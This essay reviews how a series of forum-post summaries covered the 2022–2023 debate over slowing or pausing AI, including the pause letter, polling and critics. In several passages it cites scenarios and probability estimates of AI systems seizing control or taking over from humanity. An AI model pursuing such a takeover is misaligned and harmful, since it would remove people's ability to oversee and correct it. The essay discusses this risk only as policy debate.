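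Competition affects the standards too. In "Our updated Preparedness Framework" (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

But in July 2025 Altman did postpone the release of an OpenAI open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released two such models in August. A company can accept a delay of a few weeks much more easily than the indefinite pause that worried Raemon.

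## The pause letter and the dispute over slowing AI down

Some forum authors wanted to slow the whole field, since a company that pauses alone may just lose its place to a rival. They had been arguing for months before the pause letter about how to do this and whether to try.

### The argument before the letter

The most popular post on the subject was *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published on 22 December 2022. It topped the December list on LessWrong (2022) with 551 points. Katja Grace described two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world and kills everyone. One is to build a safer machine that takes control first. The other is to try to stop people building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. Grace thought the second obviously deserved consideration. AI Impacts (2022), the research group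 she co-founded, said the post dealt with "18 or so reasons" for reflexively dismissing that response.

In the holiday issue from Rethink Priorities, Williams condensed the reasons against slowing AI down to six: it requires difficult coordination; developers are already racing; it would set safety researchers against the people who build AI; the world would lose some benefits of progress, including help with other existential risks; the idea sounds like Luddism; and it would only delay the problem.

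Grace replied that societies have often held back technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning, even when somebody stood to gain from them. She also questioned the idea of an AI race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other side does. But if the winner's AI would probably kill the winner too, neither side gains by racing, and the task is to convince both of the danger. Her argument is much weaker when a developer thinks the risk is small or expects to handle it better than its rivals would.

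In November 2022, Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen had argued that more people should work on "buying time" instead of technical research. Their post got 101 points on LessWrong, and Williams summarised it together with its sequel, "Ways to buy time". Delaying dangerous AI by a year gives everyone in the field another year to work, whereas recruiting a researcher adds only one person's work. In April 2023, Williams reported an estimate that there were about 300 technical alignment researchers. A delay of a single working day would therefore give them about 300 days of work in total, more than one person does in a year. This assumes that the people trying to cause a delay can do so.

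Williams included these posts in the Rethink Priorities overview in March 2023. Most of the methods she listed were indirect, and nobody on her list was asking for an immediate halt. People could explain the risks to AI researchers and make those risks concrete enough to be convincing. They could also encourage companies and governments to cooperate instead of competing, or get them to adopt safety standards. Some researchers preferred differential technology development, speeding up technologies that improve safety and slowing down those that reduce it.

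She then gave five counter-arguments:

- Outreach about the dangers may attract more attention to AI in general.
- The companies and governments involved may be unable to cooperate.
- People who work on a delay could be working on a solution.
- The most cautious developers may be the ones who slow down, and so fall behind.
- Safety research may need more capable models to study.

All five arguments concern whether slowing down would work or backfire. The list no longer included the lost benefits of AI, which Williams had mentioned in January, or the view that the danger is exaggerated. The third argument is the easiest to answer, because a solution may take longer than the time available. The fourth is the most serious objection to voluntary action, although a rule that binds every developer would avoid it.

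Williams saw "more consensus" that nobody should speed AI up, for example with flashy demonstrations. Grace had observed much the same. People seem to have agreed less about jobs that make AI more capable. Elsewhere in the overview, Williams reported a long argument about whether people worried about AI should ever take them. Supporters said that such jobs brought money and connections, and that some of the work would not bring transformative AI any closer. Opponents thought any acceleration was too much and that people who took these jobs could easily lose their values.

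People also disagreed about whether anyone would stop when it mattered. Zac Hatfield-Dodds expected companies and society to have time to pause if they needed to. Nate Soares pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. That research had continued even after a pandemic drew the whole world's attention to the risk.

### The letter and Williams's entry

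Zach Stein-Perlman posted the pause letter on the EA Forum on 29 March 2023. Later that day another user posted a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, under the title "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". The two posts had similar scores, 220 and 212 points, in the EA Forum (2023) listing, but Yudkowsky's had 75 comments and the letter's had 38.

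Williams put the letter first in *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April*. She quoted its main demand and said it had over 2,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. She mentioned the press coverage, then summarized in one sentence Yudkowsky's view that the letter didn't go far enough and that six months was too short to solve the safety problem.

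Her entry omits most of the letter's requests. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, though other AI development could continue. If the developers couldn't arrange the pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then oversee. The letter also proposed new rules and institutions, which the Future of Life Institute expanded on in *Policymaking in the Pause*.

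The letter's most demanding part was its standard for the protocols, which were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to show this for a model more powerful than GPT-4. Developers who took the standard seriously might have had to wait years, so the request for a pause of "at least 6 months" was less moderate than it sounded.

Williams also left out the letter's reasons, which included the risks of propaganda and job automation as well as the loss of control of civilisation. One EA Forum commenter noticed that the letter's question about propaganda had little to do with existential risk. Readers who knew only the summary could easily have assumed that all the signatories shared the same worry.

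Williams made Yudkowsky sound milder than he was. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reported in *On the FLI Open Letter* that Yudkowsky still called the letter a step in the right direction and was glad people were signing it, though he would not sign it himself.

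Mowshowitz also found many opponents of the letter, and some of their objections had already appeared on the forums. EA Forum commenters mentioned a fear that it would look like crying wolf, and one was wary of risking reputation on something that might not be well thought through. The organisers had not verified the signatures at first, and some appeared to be fake. Others doubted Musk's motives, with some reason, since he had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March and had secured thousands of processors for it. On LessWrong, a commenter thought the threat of a government moratorium was empty because the institute couldn't speak for any government. This commenter often trusted the judgement of technology executives over elected politicians'.

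Williams used none of this, possibly because she had three weeks of posts to fit into this issue. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the letter later gathered more than 33,700 signatures. The post describes the signatories as experts, but anybody could sign the letter online.

### Objections in later issues

The only critic in Williams's entry wanted a longer halt. The same issue contained one argument that could count against a halt, though it was not about the letter. Williams summarized a post by Mowshowitz on AutoGPT, a program that uses GPT-4 to pursue goals with little supervision. He suggested that since such agents were coming anyway, it could be good for people to meet weak ones early and adjust gradually. Two later entries included objections to a pause itself.

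*Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* reports Steven Byrnes's worry that a pause would free time for algorithm research. His worry depends on whether large language models will stop improving before they become transformative, as some people expect. If they do, the really dangerous systems will use different algorithms, and a pause on giant training runs would restrict the wrong thing. Byrnes suggested that people who found such algorithms should keep them out of the public domain. Someone who expects bigger language models to become dangerous by themselves has much less reason to accept his objection.

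Kelsey Piper's "The costs of caution", in the last issue, argues that some people will die during any delay to AI, because AI could speed up the scientific and economic progress that saves lives. Piper thought AI development should go more slowly, but regarded this as a strong objection to her own view.

Piper's objection is fairly weak against the six-month pause in the letter, at least for anyone who takes the risk seriously, but much stronger against an indefinite ban like Yudkowsky's. About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean 30 million more deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. On this rough calculation, which counts only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by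 7.5 points.

Both objections came from people worried about AI. The series had also covered the tactical arguments in January and March, so as a whole it was less one-sided than its entry on the letter.

### What the polls showed

The second entry in the same issue covered a YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, in which 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race and 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Williams noted that the pollsters had first told respondents about the letter and the more than 1,000 technology leaders who signed it. She did not mention that the pollsters had presented no opposing view.

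When a forum commenter raised this problem, Williams replied with a link to a second poll. YouGov had polled 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April, randomly assigning each to one of three wordings. One gave no arguments, another repeated the original question, and the third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Williams gave support under the wording without arguments as 58%, though YouGov's article has 57%. Rethink Priorities also ran a survey.

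| Poll and wording | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, repeat without arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, repeat with original wording | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, repeat with both sides | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but the evidence is limited because each version went to only about 330 people, giving a margin of error of five or six points. Support changed more between the two polls, falling by eight points with the same wording, perhaps because the letter was no longer fresh news or because YouGov had changed the earlier questions. Rethink Priorities thought its somewhat more neutral wording might explain its lower figure. A further 20% of its respondents were neutral. A majority supported a short pause in every version, but 69% probably overstates settled support.

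"Concerned" is also a weak word. In the repeat poll, 46% of respondents were again at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons, 42% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. AI ranked fifth among the nine possible causes.

In the overview, Williams had cited a February 2023 survey in which 55% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. She concluded that support for regulation seemed to be growing slowly. But the only change over time she gave was in the share who thought AI could eventually threaten human existence, which had risen from 44% in 2015 to 55%.

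One forum commenter warned that when people are asked about something they know nothing about, their answers hardly affect how they vote. A later survey of 3,008 registered voters supports this. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### How Williams presented the camps

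Williams usually wrote "the author argues" and rarely showed her own opinion. That phrasing is fair to unpopular authors, but readers can't tell from it whether an author speaks for many people or hardly anyone.

Williams's notes on top comments could include opposing views. In the last issue, for example, she noted a comment that challenged the studies behind a post on vegan cat food. But this was possible only when readers had disagreed publicly, and it depended on which comments other forum users liked.

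Her most direct account of two camps was the entry on a Twitter argument between Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun proposed making AI easier to steer by having it optimise set objectives while it runs. He didn't think it was especially hard to match these objectives to human values, and told Yudkowsky to stop scaremongering. Yudkowsky answered that LeCun was ignoring a real risk, and that it is difficult to get a trained system to pursue the objective its developers chose, a problem known as inner alignment. LeCun's plan assumes that engineers can do this, which Yudkowsky doubted.

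Williams gave LeCun slightly more space than Yudkowsky. She took the exchange from a post by Mowshowitz but left out his response to it, which makes her version more neutral than her source. The entry doesn't mention the pause, though LeCun had publicly opposed it on 7 April in an online discussion with Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher.

The same issue has a good example of how she handled numbers. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Williams gave all three parts of this figure:

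- 22% for a takeover by AI
- 9% for extinction from other effects of AI or of rapid change, such as a more destructive war
- 15% for other irreversible mistakes during fast technological change, such as creating a permanent dystopia

Christiano's 46% includes outcomes in which most people survive. He put the chance that most humans would die within the ten years at 20%, of which 11 points came from a takeover and 9 from other causes, and he did not assume that a takeover would kill everyone. He warned that his numbers were unstable. More than half of the 46% comes from causes other than a takeover, and two of its three parts involve change that is too fast for people to manage, so someone who thought the alignment problem was nearly solved could still want to slow AI down.

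Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, appeared in the last issue after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about AI. According to Williams's entry, he thought Google had acted responsibly but that the big technology companies would not stop competing without global regulation. He had not signed the letter, but he had come to expect AI smarter than humans much sooner than the 30 to 50 years or more he once predicted.

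The overview gave the side worried about existential risk the advantage of the last word. Williams explained that forum authors had written the main arguments for a high risk in earlier years, so the recent posts were mostly criticisms and answers to criticisms. But she followed the arguments against a high risk with a section of "counters" and included no replies to the counters.

The most important omission is critics who focus on the harms AI already causes. On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that the pause letter cited, published a reply to the letter. They objected that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what their systems were trained on. Williams's last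 four issues have no entry on this reply.

Similar critics appear elsewhere in the series, though usually through someone who disagreed with them. The Rethink Priorities issue for 31 October to 6 November 2022 included a video by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who accused longtermists of not caring about present suffering. The entry summarises a forum user who rejected most of what she said. Later in November, Rethink Priorities published Williams's summary of a socialist's replies to progressive criticisms of effective altruism, which gives each criticism a line or two before its rebuttal. In the overview, discriminatory output from chatbots came up mainly because several authors feared that people would confuse it with the danger of losing control of AI, and that this would weaken support for work on that danger. The forums' own interests explain much of this coverage.

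### Later calls for a halt

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, asked on LessWrong "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?" He contrasted people who think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it safely first with those who think nobody should race to build it. This division separates OpenAI's strategy from Yudkowsky's demand more clearly than anything in Williams's summaries. It is less useful for placing people like Piper, who wanted to go slower and took the downsides of doing so seriously, or LeCun, who didn't accept the premise. By late 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued five companies to block further work on the most advanced models, according to "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (Claims Journal, November 2026).
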